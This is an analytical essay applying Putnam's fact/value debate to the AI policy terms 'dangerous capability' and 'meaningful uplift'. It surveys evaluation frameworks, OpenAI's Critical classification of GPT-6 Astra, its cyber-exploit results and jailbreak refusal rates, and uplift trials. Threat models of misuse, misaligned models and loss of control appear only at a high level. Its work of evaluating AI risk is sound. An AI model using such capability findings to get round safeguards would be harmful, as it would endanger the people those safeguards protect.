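The Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström attacked a more ambitious version of the claim. In an earlier book Putnam had written that without values such as coherence "we have no world and no facts". Bergström (2002), in *Putnam on the Fact-Value Dichotomy*, a reply to those earlier writings, compares two sentences:

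- Smoking causes cancer.
- Smoking ought to be made a criminal offence.

Bergström is willing to suppose that scientists accept the first sentence partly because they value coherent theories. But this only explains how they came to believe it. They do not cite the value of coherence as evidence that smoking causes cancer, and the sentence does not imply that coherence is valuable. Smoking causes cancer because of how our bodies are built, and would do so even if coherence had no value. The first sentence is therefore still factual and the second still evaluative.

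That seems right, and it defeats the claim that facts themselves depend on our values. It does less damage to Putnam's 2002 book. Putnam had earlier defined truth as what people would be justified in believing under ideal conditions, which ties truth closely to standards of justification, but he had dropped that theory by 1994. His later argument requires only that people use values in deciding what to accept as a fact, and Bergström grants this for the sake of argument.

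### "Cruel" without the word "cruel"

Putnam's best-known argument is about the meaning of thick words. He challenges those who split "cruel" into a neutral description and an attitude to state the description. Hare seems to have had "causing deep suffering" in mind. But surgeons caused terrible pain before anaesthesia without normally being cruel, and someone who deliberately debauches a gifted young person so that the talent comes to nothing may be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels obvious pain. Putnam adds that "suffering" and "deep" are not neutral either, since "suffering" means more than pain and "deep" means more than a lot. He concludes that no one can state the descriptive meaning of "cruel" without using "cruel" or a synonym.

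The examples defeat Hare's paraphrase, but they do not show that every other paraphrase will fail. Even if every paraphrase did fail, it would not follow that the description and the evaluation are inseparable. Imagine a language with a special word for the smell of coffee, which speakers use only when they are praising it. They could not describe the smell without mentioning coffee or using their special word. But the smell and the praise would still be separable, because a visitor who loathed coffee could recognize the smell.

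Putnam would say that cruelty is different, because a person can recognize it reliably only if she can see, at least in imagination, what is bad about it. This is McDowell's point about the outsider, which Putnam cites. It is more persuasive than the argument from the missing paraphrase, but Elstein and Hurka accept it and still separate description from evaluation, by letting an evaluation help to decide what the word covers. Putnam's objection therefore works against analyses that add an attitude to a neutral description, but not against theirs.

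Bergström answers the challenge more directly, using Putnam's earlier example, "considerate". He suggests that a speaker can call John considerate as a true and neutral description while leaving open whether this is to his credit. But people may need to evaluate an act before they can tell whether it was considerate. Suppose a man keeps a frightening diagnosis from his elderly mother. His sister thinks it considerate to spare her the worry, while his brother thinks it inconsiderate to keep her from decisions about her own life. Even if they both promise not to praise or blame him, they will still disagree about whether he was considerate. Bergström has shown that a speaker can use a thick word without praising anyone, but not that a neutral observer could always tell when the word applies.

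Putnam's position is not entirely clear. He says that a historian can use "cruel" purely descriptively, for example to report that a monarch's cruelties provoked rebellions. He also says that even this use depends on an ability to take up an evaluative point of view. The two claims are compatible if the historian needs that point of view to identify the cruelties but is not condemning them when she writes. Rosiak-Zięba still finds his idea of a thick concept "a bit enigmatic".

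Even if Putnam is right about "cruel", Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is" may still hold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a thick word threatens that claim only if evaluation is part of its meaning and some neutral description guarantees, by meaning alone, that the word applies. Foot thought she had such a description for "rude". Putnam offers none for "cruel", and his argument suggests that one would be hard to find.

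Bergström also defends the divide in another way. "Bill Clinton is a good president" seems to be both factual and evaluative, since it describes Clinton as a president and praises him. Bergström proposes to count all such mixed statements as evaluative, which makes it true by definition that no statement is both. But an "evaluative" statement may then consist largely of factual claims, so evidence can refute it, as it would here if Clinton had never been president. Bergström does not deny this. He argues only that Putnam has not shown that evaluative statements can be true, and his own version of the dichotomy leaves open whether they can be. He is defending a way of classifying statements, while Putnam's main complaint is about people who think that value judgments are beyond the reach of reason.

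### What would follow if Putnam were right

If Putnam is right, people can argue about value judgements and have better or worse grounds for them. He calls the fact/value dichotomy a "discussion-stopper", because someone who says "that's a value judgement" can avoid examining his own convictions. His example is the economist Lionel Robbins, who declared in the 1930s that when people disagree about ends "it is a case of thy blood or mine". Robbins also persuaded economists that it was meaningless to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. They could no longer say, as A. C. Pigou had in 1920, that the same sum of money matters more to a poor person than to a rich one.

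The economists still wanted to judge how well an economy was doing without making value judgements, so they settled on Pareto optimality, the state in which no one can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Putnam points out that the defeat of Nazi Germany fails by this standard, since it left Hitler worse off. And if economists favour the standard because they think everyone's satisfaction has an equal claim, they have made a value judgement. People who ask others to "stick to the facts" may be relying on unstated judgements of this kind without noticing, which prevents anyone from arguing with them.

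Putnam's argument, if correct, would not make measurements mere opinion. Someone had to decide what would count as a complete working attack on ExploitBench, and a different decision might have produced a different score for GLM-5.3. But after that decision, the logs determined the score, regardless of what anyone thinks of open models. Nor would the argument show that evidence can never settle a question, since evidence has settled whether smoking causes cancer. Putnam's argument applies to words like "cruel", and gives no reason to think that "feathers" or "cancer" contains a hidden moral judgment.

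How people should reason about values, once they accept that they can, is less clear. *The Last Collapse?* praises Putnam for showing that the dichotomy can lead to disastrous policies, but finds his attempt to build an ethical theory in its place somewhat weak. David Gordon makes a similar complaint in *The Facts of Economic Life* (2002), which appeared in the Mises Review, a publication of an institute that promotes free-market economics. He accepts Putnam's criticism of the Pareto standard. But he argues that even if a thousand dollars matters more to a starving man than to Bill Gates, showing that anyone should take the money from Gates requires a further ethical principle, which Putnam does not supply.

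Faerna (2008), in *Moral Disagreement and the "Fact/Value Entanglement"*, accepts that facts and values are entangled and asks how this affects disagreement. He compares Putnam with Charles Stevenson, an American philosopher sympathetic to the positivists, who separated disagreements in belief from disagreements in attitude so that people could see which part of a moral quarrel evidence might settle. Putnam says that people can always continue the discussion, but also that they justify their standards by those same standards. Faerna worries that two communities with different values could each be justified in their own eyes and have nothing further to say to each other. Putnam recommends cooperative, democratic inquiry and discussion, but Faerna suspects that this appeals mainly to people who already hold democratic values.

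The worry is most serious for people who share almost no values. Those who share many, as the two sides in the dispute over GLM-5.3 seem to, can argue from those shared values. Stevenson and Putnam might well give them the same advice for a long time, which is to find out what is true about the model and see how much they still disagree. Stevenson thought only persuasion could help with any disagreement that remained, whereas Putnam thought people could still give one another reasons.

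## "Dangerous capability"

The researchers who brought the term "dangerous capability" into AI policy in 2023 could not say exactly where it starts to apply, and others were still proposing definitions in September 2026. Yet it seems the easiest of the three terms to settle by measurement, because testers can find out whether a model can break into a computer, and few people doubt that break-ins do harm.

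### Definitions from 2023 to 2026

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, listed nine dangerous capabilities. These include plainly threatening ones, such as skill at attacking computer systems or obtaining weapons, and less obviously threatening ones, such as long-term planning, political strategy and awareness of being tested. They were concerned with extreme harm, meaning tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or serious political disruption such as a war between states. They proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned (pursues aims its developers did not intend).

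Two months later Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed rules for general-purpose models that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Their examples included enabling a non-expert to make a new biological or chemical weapon and producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader. They admitted it was unclear where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous". An expert regulator could keep a list, but might lengthen it over the years until it burdened harmless work. A legislature could instead tell the regulator what to consider, such as the size and probability of the harm a model would add. They expected such estimates to be "exceedingly difficult and contentious".

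Companies later turned such lists into thresholds. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. A model reaches the "high" threshold if its release could "substantially contribute" to any of Meta's scenarios for how a catastrophe could happen. In one scenario, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software far more cheaply or quickly than a team of human experts, who would need a month or more to find them.

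In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a dangerous capability as a model's ability to "advance a black-box adversary along a misuse ...". A black-box adversary can question the model but cannot inspect or alter it. They tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological topics, measuring each model's knowledge, how well it resisted repeated attempts to persuade it to help, and how usable its answers were when it complied. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted.

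Meta usually tests a version of the model without its safeguards, so refusals make little difference. A model that can explain how to culture a pathogen but almost always refuses to do so could look dangerous in Meta's tests and much less dangerous in the resistance scores of Jin and colleagues. Jin and colleagues report their three measures separately and choose not to combine them. Their results can show which model scores higher on knowledge and which on resistance, but nobody can say which is more dangerous overall without deciding how much each measure matters.

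### An ability, a threat and a harm

Each of these definitions combines an ability that testers can look for, a threat model (who would use the ability, and against whom) and a judgement that the resulting harm would be severe.

| Source | Ability | Threat | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues | Nine kinds, including hacking, persuasion and planning | Any misuse, or a misaligned model | Tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars, or serious political disruption |
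| Anderljung and colleagues | For example, helping a non-expert to make a new weapon | Deliberate misuse or accident | Major physical harm, or disruption of key social functions, on a global scale |
| Meta, for cyberattacks | For example, finding and exploiting flaws in complex software | State and non-state attackers, skilled or unskilled | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
| Jin and colleagues | Hazardous knowledge, resistance to pressure, usable output | A non-expert with no laboratory who can only question the model | Not measured; they rate the output and not its effects |

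Suppose testers find that a model can build a working attack on an old web browser. Their result establishes the ability only for one version of the model, with particular tools and a particular budget. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, ask evaluators to specify such conditions. Anyone who calls the ability dangerous also assumes, for example, that criminals can get the model and that many hospitals still use the browser. These are factual claims too, though testers can't check them in a laboratory. Calling the ability dangerous also requires a value judgment that shutting down hospitals is a severe harm and defacing a school's website is not.

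Whether a model's capability is dangerous depends partly on the model's surroundings. Suppose a model can exploit a flaw in a browser that hospitals use. If every hospital updates its browser to fix the flaw, the model's ability stays the same but the danger largely disappears. Anderljung and colleagues expect that better defences against advanced AI could take a model out of the category they want to regulate. A laboratory that tests only the model can therefore establish only part of what "dangerous" implies.

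### Could an outsider sort them?

McDowell's test is whether an outsider who did not understand the evaluation behind a word could still apply the word to new cases. Suppose she knows a lot about computing and biology but has no idea why people object to break-ins or epidemics. She can run the tests and read the logs if someone tells her to look for models that can build attacks using flaws unknown to the software's makers, and gives her a list of the systems that matter. She would probably classify GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview about as well as anyone else.

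She would find it harder to extend the list of nine capabilities. She might wonder whether to add recognizing faces in street camera footage, inventing addictive games or finding tax loopholes. She could not work out from the mechanics of weapon-making and political forecasting why both are on the list and web browsing is not. Shevlane and colleagues say that they omit many generally useful abilities, including browsing, even though these could contribute to extreme harm.

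The outsider could do better with a rule about consequences, such as "include whatever would help someone to kill many people or destroy a great deal of property". She can apply that rule without caring about death or destruction. But Shevlane and colleagues also count "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse" as an extreme harm, and to know whether public discourse has got worse, she needs some idea of what good discourse is. She would have similar trouble with "manipulation", which is also a thick word. A charity and a swindler may both use a sad photograph to get money, and people who call only the swindler manipulative are partly judging that he treats his victims unfairly.

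The outsider can therefore tell which capabilities are dangerous when the harm is specified as deaths or money, but not when it is something like damage to public debate. Even in the second case, McDowell requires only that she understand what people care about. This is much easier to understand for danger than for chastity, because people who disagree about much else still fear epidemics.

### "Flammable" and "toxic"

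People who think "dangerous capability" is a descriptive term can argue that it works like "flammable". Under the international system for labelling chemicals, a liquid is flammable if its flash point, the lowest temperature at which its vapour will ignite, is no higher than 93 °C. The rule exists to prevent fires, but an arsonist and a firefighter applying it would classify liquids the same way. On this view, whether a model can build an attack is likewise a fact about what would happen if someone tried.

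Calling something "dangerous" does not always condemn it, either. Football commentators praise a dangerous striker, whom only the other team has reason to fear. For Anderljung and colleagues, at least, calling a capability dangerous does not settle which rules should apply to it. In one experiment, researchers set a narrow drug-discovery program to look for poisons, and it identified over 40,000 candidate molecules. Anderljung and colleagues accept that specialized programs like this could be "sufficiently dangerous", but leave them to more targeted rules than the ones they propose.

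"Toxic" is a closer comparison than "flammable". Flammable liquids all burn, whereas cyanide and lead injure the body in different ways. Toxicity also depends on the victim, since an amount of chocolate that is safe for a child can kill a dog. But once someone has specified the species and the injury, toxicologists can measure the harmful dose, and their result won't depend on how much they care about the animal. A defender of the descriptive view can argue that a dangerous capability is likewise measurable once someone has specified the victims and the harm.

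This is a good account of much of the testing on cyberattacks and weapons. It works less well when the victim is a society, because biologists broadly agree on what counts as a damaged liver, but there is no similar agreement on what counts as a damaged democracy. The comparison also assumes that someone has already chosen the victims and the harms. Chemists can leave that choice unstated because hardly anyone disputes it, but people in AI policy do dispute it, and authors have made different choices.

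### What gets onto the list

Shevlane and colleagues included persuasion and political strategy in 2023. Neither has an area of its own in Meta's current framework, although Meta does cover large-scale scams under cybersecurity. Meta considers only outcomes that meet four criteria:

- People can identify a plausible route to the outcome and simulate it.
- The effects would be devastating and on a large scale.
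- Nobody could bring the outcome about at that scale or cost with existing tools and without general-purpose AI.
- The effects would be immediate, or impossible to remedy.

The last criterion can exclude a harm that unfolds slowly, such as a gradual loss of trust in elections, however serious it becomes. Meta does not deny that such harms are serious, and says it deals with them through other processes. It chose the criteria to make the framework workable, which is sensible, but the resulting list consists of harms that are both severe and convenient to test for. Someone who cares more about slow political damage than about sudden financial loss would want a different list, and no test of a model could show which list is right.

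The lists give some attention to governments. Meta considers attackers who work for states, and Shevlane and colleagues include the "widespread disempowerment" of the public among extreme harms. But some work leaves out military use. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) acknowledges that military uses of AI bring a range of risks, but it covers only non-military settings, "in keeping with its research focus". Shevlane and colleagues set aside "structural" risks, which depend heavily on how AI interacts with larger political and economic forces, because tests of a model reveal less about them. These decisions about scope and method don't show that the authors consider harm by armies less serious, but anyone who used such a list as a complete guide to dangerous uses of AI would overlook much of what states might do with it.

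The use of models by states also raises a question about the word "misuse", on which Shevlane and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both rely. If a criminal gang uses a model to shut down a power company, hardly anyone would hesitate to call that misuse. If an intelligence service does the same thing in a hostile country, its own government may call it a lawful operation, and the other country's government may call it an attack. The model's ability and the damage may be identical in both cases. People who disagree about whether the operation was misuse may agree on every fact about it and differ only over whether it was justified.

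### Is the danger in the model or in the setting?

In *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), John Burden objects to the idea of testing for dangerous capabilities. He argues that writing malware is more the application of a general capability, programming, to a dangerous task than a separate capability. A model that programs well can also defend networks. Most capabilities can be dangerous in some application, and having one tells us little about whether anyone will use it harmfully. Most people could hurt someone, but social norms and incentives usually stop them. Burden would rather researchers looked for the circumstances that lead to dangerous behaviour.

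He also worries that the label directs attention away from other dangers. A medical system might have only beneficial abilities and still do great harm by failing to treat patients of a particular race. Shevlane and colleagues leave out harm from models that perform important tasks badly because they think existing kinds of tests suit it best.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that safety depends largely on the context in which people use a model. Their example is phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. A phishing email may look like any other message about an urgent deadline, because the harmful part is the web page or file, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. A developer could therefore reliably stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping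 it from writing ordinary ones. They conclude that much of the protection should come from defences such as email filters.

Defenders of capability testing can accept much of this. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do, and propose testing each separately. When they call a model dangerous "assuming" misuse or misalignment, they are not predicting either, just as someone who labels petrol flammable is not predicting a fire. A useful capability can still be dangerous. Petrol's flammability, for example, makes it both useful and hazardous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that capabilities are an imperfect proxy for risk but easier to evaluate.

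Another reply concerns open models. Developers who rely on the setting for safety need some control over it, and Z.ai has none over the computers on which strangers run GLM-5.3. The setting still matters, because software companies can repair their products and email providers can filter messages. But a model's abilities matter more to the decision about release when its developer cannot monitor users or withdraw access.

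Later evidence counts partly against Burden. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialized in security work. *The Vanguard USA's OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers (2026)* reports the company's claim that it beats GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general flagship, on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. If that is right, developers can train hacking skill further separately from general programming ability, so it is not just that ability applied to a different task.

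Burden's point that attack and defence draw on the same skill holds up better. The same article repeats two accounts of what GPT-6 Cyber did with the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The trade publication CyberScoop reported that it developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, while TechCrunch reported that the project scanned for 948 potential issues and prepared patches for them. An attacker's exploits and a maintainer's patches both require a model that can find the flaws.

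### The comparison with "intelligence"

Intelligence is another thick concept. In *Making Intelligence*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and Leif Hancox-Li consider whether researchers can remove the values from it by replacing the everyday word with a technical one. Psychologists have tried this with Spearman's *g*, a statistical factor that reflects the tendency of people who do well at one mental task to do well at others. Some researchers propose studying *g* instead of arguing about what intelligence really is.

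Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li answer that *g* covers only the most general level of ability. Researchers still disagree about how many narrower families of ability exist and which tasks belong to each, and some have long worried that *g* itself varies with the choice of tasks. Practical purposes also influence what the tests cover. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed the first IQ test in 1905 to help schools identify pupils with learning difficulties. Researchers often defend a test by showing that it predicts outcomes people consider important, and deciding which outcomes are important is a value judgement.

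The same thing happens when researchers redefine danger as "advancing an adversary along a misuse path". Someone still has to choose the paths, although the phrase sounds more technical than "dangerous". Danger also has no established equivalent of *g*. Jin and colleagues found only weak to moderate correlations, between 0.33 and 0.56, among their three measures across the twelve models, so a high score on one does not reliably predict high scores on the others.

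The comparison has limits, partly because people disagree deeply about which mental abilities deserve admiration but much less about whether epidemics are bad. The central cases on a list of dangerous capabilities are therefore likely to be less controversial than those on a list of abilities that make someone intelligent. "Intelligent" is also a compliment, whereas the appeal of a dangerous ability depends on the buyer. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to sell its models for cyberdefence and regards those sales as a critical source of revenue, so the company has reason to advertise much the same skill that its safety rules treat as a hazard.

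### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

In August OpenAI wrote, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. On 1 September 2026 it classified Astra as Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. Under OpenAI's rules a model is Critical if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks of every severity on "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a complete attack of a new kind on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal. Neither condition mentions the people who use the model.

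OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the benchmark on which Anthropic had compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently revealed serious flaws in the same Chrome software. Astra succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrote much less text. It also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attack.

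Security experts then led tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack that ran commands on the computer itself after the browser opened a file. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control.

These results are impressive, but OpenAI still had to interpret its own definition. The expert tests it describes covered one browser and one operating system, while the definition requires "many" systems. OpenAI also says the level means a model can work "without a person guiding each step", which is a looser condition than working without human intervention. Someone could accept every test result and still doubt that Astra had met the definition. So far this is only vagueness, which OpenAI could remove by naming a number of systems, but the right number depends partly on how bad it would be to restrict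 a harmless model or release a harmful one.

The classification triggered OpenAI's rules for Critical models. The company had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and it judged that the stronger safeguards now reduced the risk of severe harm enough to go ahead.

### Who may hold it

Two days later OpenAI released Astra. Organizations in its Daybreak programme for security work got access first, and paying ChatGPT subscribers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In the system card, the safety document published with a model, OpenAI (2026) called Astra both its first Critical model and the most capable it had "ever broadly deployed". The Critical label therefore did not rule out public release.

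Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. Customers of Daybreak Blue, the programme's tier for defenders, would get access later. OpenAI had trained the ordinary version to refuse harmful requests. In tests that used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

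Some of the results OpenAI published to support the classification came from a version of Astra with Daybreak Blue access, which the company noted was not the default. A subscriber and an approved tester may therefore get very different help from the same model. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety depends on the setting. It also supports their critics, because OpenAI would have no reason to restrict access if the underlying model lacked the ability.

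As OpenAI defines it, "Critical" describes what a model such as Astra can do, much as "toxic at high doses" describes what a drug does. The label doesn't determine who may have the model, whereas "prescription-only" restricts who may have a drug. OpenAI's rules attach requirements to the label, so people who hear that a model is Critical can reasonably expect restrictions. But the rules require adequate safeguards without specifying who may use the model. Another company could accept that Astra was Critical and offer its full abilities to every hospital, to one government or to nobody.

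To choose among these, a company has to decide whom to trust and whose protection matters most. OpenAI gave part of its answer in its cybersecurity action plan, which rejected both "unrestricted release" and confining the most advanced cyber abilities to a few selected organizations. By August 2026 it had divided Daybreak into Blue and Red tiers, open only to approved users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. GPT-6 Cyber went first to a limited number of customers in the Red tier, who use advanced models to test systems by attacking them. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the limits that researchers set.

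The approved users include governments. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the European Union's cyber agency and the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland as organizations with access to its cyber models. Ukraine uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. OpenAI also supported a NATO-linked exercise in which participants built AI agents for "cyber operations" under human oversight. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, explained the choice in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*: "The people defending our democracies should have the most advanced technology on their side." A government that regards NATO as a threat could agree with all of OpenAI's test results and still conclude that the company had given a dangerous capability to the wrong people.

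The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers who do defensive work say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. They can object to the limits and still accept everything OpenAI has said about what its models can do.

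## "Meaningful uplift"

A model that can give instructions for causing serious harm may add little danger if anyone could find the same instructions in a library. Developers' rules on biological and chemical weapons therefore rely heavily on uplift, the increase the model makes in what people can do. Testers can estimate uplift by giving the model to one group but not another and comparing how many people in each succeed. Calling the uplift "meaningful" adds the claim that it is large enough to require action.

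"Meaningful uplift" is easier to separate into facts and values than "cruel". It resembles "nepotism" as Elstein and Hurka analyse it, since someone with no opinion about how much a mother should favour her own child could still measure how much she does. Similarly, two people can agree that a model doubles novices' chances at some task and disagree about whether that is meaningful. The facts and values therefore seem separable in this case. A trial could in principle give both people the same figure, but researchers have to make several choices before they have one.

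### Difference or ratio

Researchers can subtract the success rate without the model from the rate with it, or divide the rate with it by the rate without it. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Success without the model | Success with the model | Ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 | 4 |
| Easier task | 20% | 28% | 1.4 | 80 |

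The model's help with the hard task is much more alarming when measured by the ratio, but its help with the easier task is twenty times as great when measured by the difference. Both calculations are correct. If a thousand people attempt each task and every success does the same harm, the difference is the better guide because it is proportional to the additional harm. But if a success at the hard task might kill thousands of people, while a success at the easier one might set a company back a day, the hard task's four extra successes would matter more than the easier task's eighty. To say which increase is worse, someone has to estimate how many people will try each task and judge how bad each outcome would be.

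*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends the ratio as the main measure, on the grounds that anyone can understand "five times as likely" and that a ratio has no units, so researchers can compare tasks scored in different ways. The ratio may also carry over from a proxy task to the real activity better than a difference does. If novices in a study fail far more often than determined attackers would, the number of extra successes in the study is a poor guide to the number in the world, but the proportional increase might be similar.

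But the ratio is hard to interpret when many people succeed without the model, or when nobody does. If 25% of people succeed without the model, even perfect assistance can only quadruple the success rate. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of five as an example of the smallest effect that should concern safety researchers, but no model could reach it on a task that more than a fifth of people can do unaided. They propose treating an infinite ratio, where nobody succeeds without the model and someone succeeds with it, as a warning that the model has made an incapable person capable, which deserves the closest scrutiny. That is sensible if the task was impossible without the model, but even if 1% of people could do it unaided, a control group of 50 would contain no successes about 60% of the time.

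### "Significant", "meaningful" and "material"

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) lists the thresholds for biological weapons that the Forum's members had set by May 2025. Most of these thresholds also covered chemical weapons, and some covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Company | Help that counts | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "Material uplift" for a non-expert | Other publicly available research or tools |
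| Anthropic | "Significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical background | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | "Significantly assist" someone with few resources | None in the threshold |
| Meta | Small groups of low or moderate skill gain "sufficient" ability | Existing tools and resources |
| Microsoft | "Meaningful uplift", for several levels of skill | None in the threshold |
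| OpenAI | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Tools available in 2021 |

The Frontier Model Forum saw an emerging consensus in these thresholds, since all of them concern help for people with limited expertise. The thresholds are much less consistent about how much help is too much. Their wording alone doesn't establish whether "material" uplift is more or less than "meaningful" uplift. The Forum accepted that, because "significant" is ambiguous, "developers must still exercise judgment" about which level of uplift is acceptable and which should trigger action. It added that this subjectivity may make companies' results hard to compare, and suggested that companies agree on a definition.

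Meta (2025) said in its February framework that it would not release a model that provided "significant uplift", but it did not define the term with a number. In a footnote, Meta explained that the science of evaluation could not yet provide definitive quantitative measures of uplift. Experts would advise, and senior decision-makers would approve the final assessment.

This explanation is incomplete. Better science might one day let Meta report that a model multiplies novices' success by exactly 1.8, but Meta would still have to decide whether that increase was significant.

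The current wording is no more exact. Meta has replaced "significant uplift" with "substantially contribute", and its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 uses two categories, CB-1 for help with making known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Kinds of weapon are easier to define than amounts of help, but a developer still has to decide how much help with a known weapon puts a model in CB-1.

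### Compared with what?

Uplift always depends on a baseline, and the same model can look dangerous against one and harmless against another. The best-known treatment of this problem, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, defines marginal risk as the additional risk from open models compared with older technology, closed models or some other reference point. For example, an open model may give accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, but it adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia.

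Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to work through six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Present evidence of the additional risk, given those existing risks and defences.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against that additional risk.
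6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They also tried the method on two cases. They concluded that open models at the time added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, but had made it much easier for non-experts to produce fake sexual images of real people. The finding about software flaws is from early 2024, long before GLM-5.3, and marginal risk can change whenever the models or the defences do.

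The analyst may also choose a hypothetical baseline. To assess whether a company should publish a model's weights, the analyst might compare that with offering the model only through the company's own servers. The answer then depends partly on how well the company's safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, since users have bypassed the safeguards on closed models too.

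The choice is harder when the available tools improve over time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1% of novices can do some dangerous task with the tools available in year 1. Every year a developer releases a new model that raises the success rate by half, and the next year everyone has that model.

| Year | Success with existing tools | Success with the new model | Ratio to existing tools | Ratio to year 1 tools |
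|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 2.3% | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.3% | 3.4% | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 3.4% | 5.1% | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 5.1% | 7.6% | 1.5 | 7.6 |

A rule might require safeguards when a model doubles novices' success rate. If developers compare each new model with existing tools, and each one falls short of doubling the rate, the rule never applies, even if novices end up succeeding more than seven times as often as they did at the start. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a "shifting goalpost". Anthropic and OpenAI avoided it by fixing their baselines at 2023 and 2021, respectively.

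A fixed baseline has the opposite fault. In year 5, a model that adds nothing to existing tools would still score 5.1 against the tools of year 1, even though withholding it would protect nobody. The Forum therefore worries that a fixed year may be too inflexible in the long run, and regards the right baseline as an open question.

Some of this disagreement disappears once people notice they are asking different questions. Someone deciding whether to withhold one model needs to know what it adds to the tools people already have. A health ministry deciding how much to spend on defence needs to know how far the total danger has risen. But developers also disagree about responsibility. Each can truthfully report that its own model added only 50% to what was already there, and that another company would soon have released something similar. Whether a company should answer for only the increase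 from its own model or for its share of the total increase is a moral question, and the two baselines imply different answers.

Meta has changed its baseline since 2025. Its earlier framework covered only outcomes that nobody could bring about "with existing tools and resources", which by then included a great deal of AI. The current version excludes general-purpose AI from the comparison, so models that Meta or anyone else has already released no longer make the next one look harmless.

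### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a working laboratory. The trial, held in the summer of 2025, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked for one group of 76. The other 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen out dangerous requests. Both groups spent eight weeks on the same five biology tasks, chosen to represent skills that could be misused. The assessors did not know who had used a model.

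Before the trial began, the researchers chose their main measure, the share of people who completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed it. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest lead was on a task that 68.8% completed with models and 55.3% without, a gap that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

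Because so few people had finished the sequence, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% probability under their model that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. A figure below 1 would mean that AI made people less successful. They put the probability that AI helped at all at about 85%.

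This trial found no statistically significant uplift, since chance could easily explain the gap between four successes and five. A developer could announce this as "no significant uplift", but in a safety framework "significant" means important, and the trial did not show that the uplift was unimportant. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The actual rates were much lower, and the researchers calculated that at those rates the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers stop reporting "no significant difference" in such cases and instead test whether the effect falls within limits that people must agree on beforehand.

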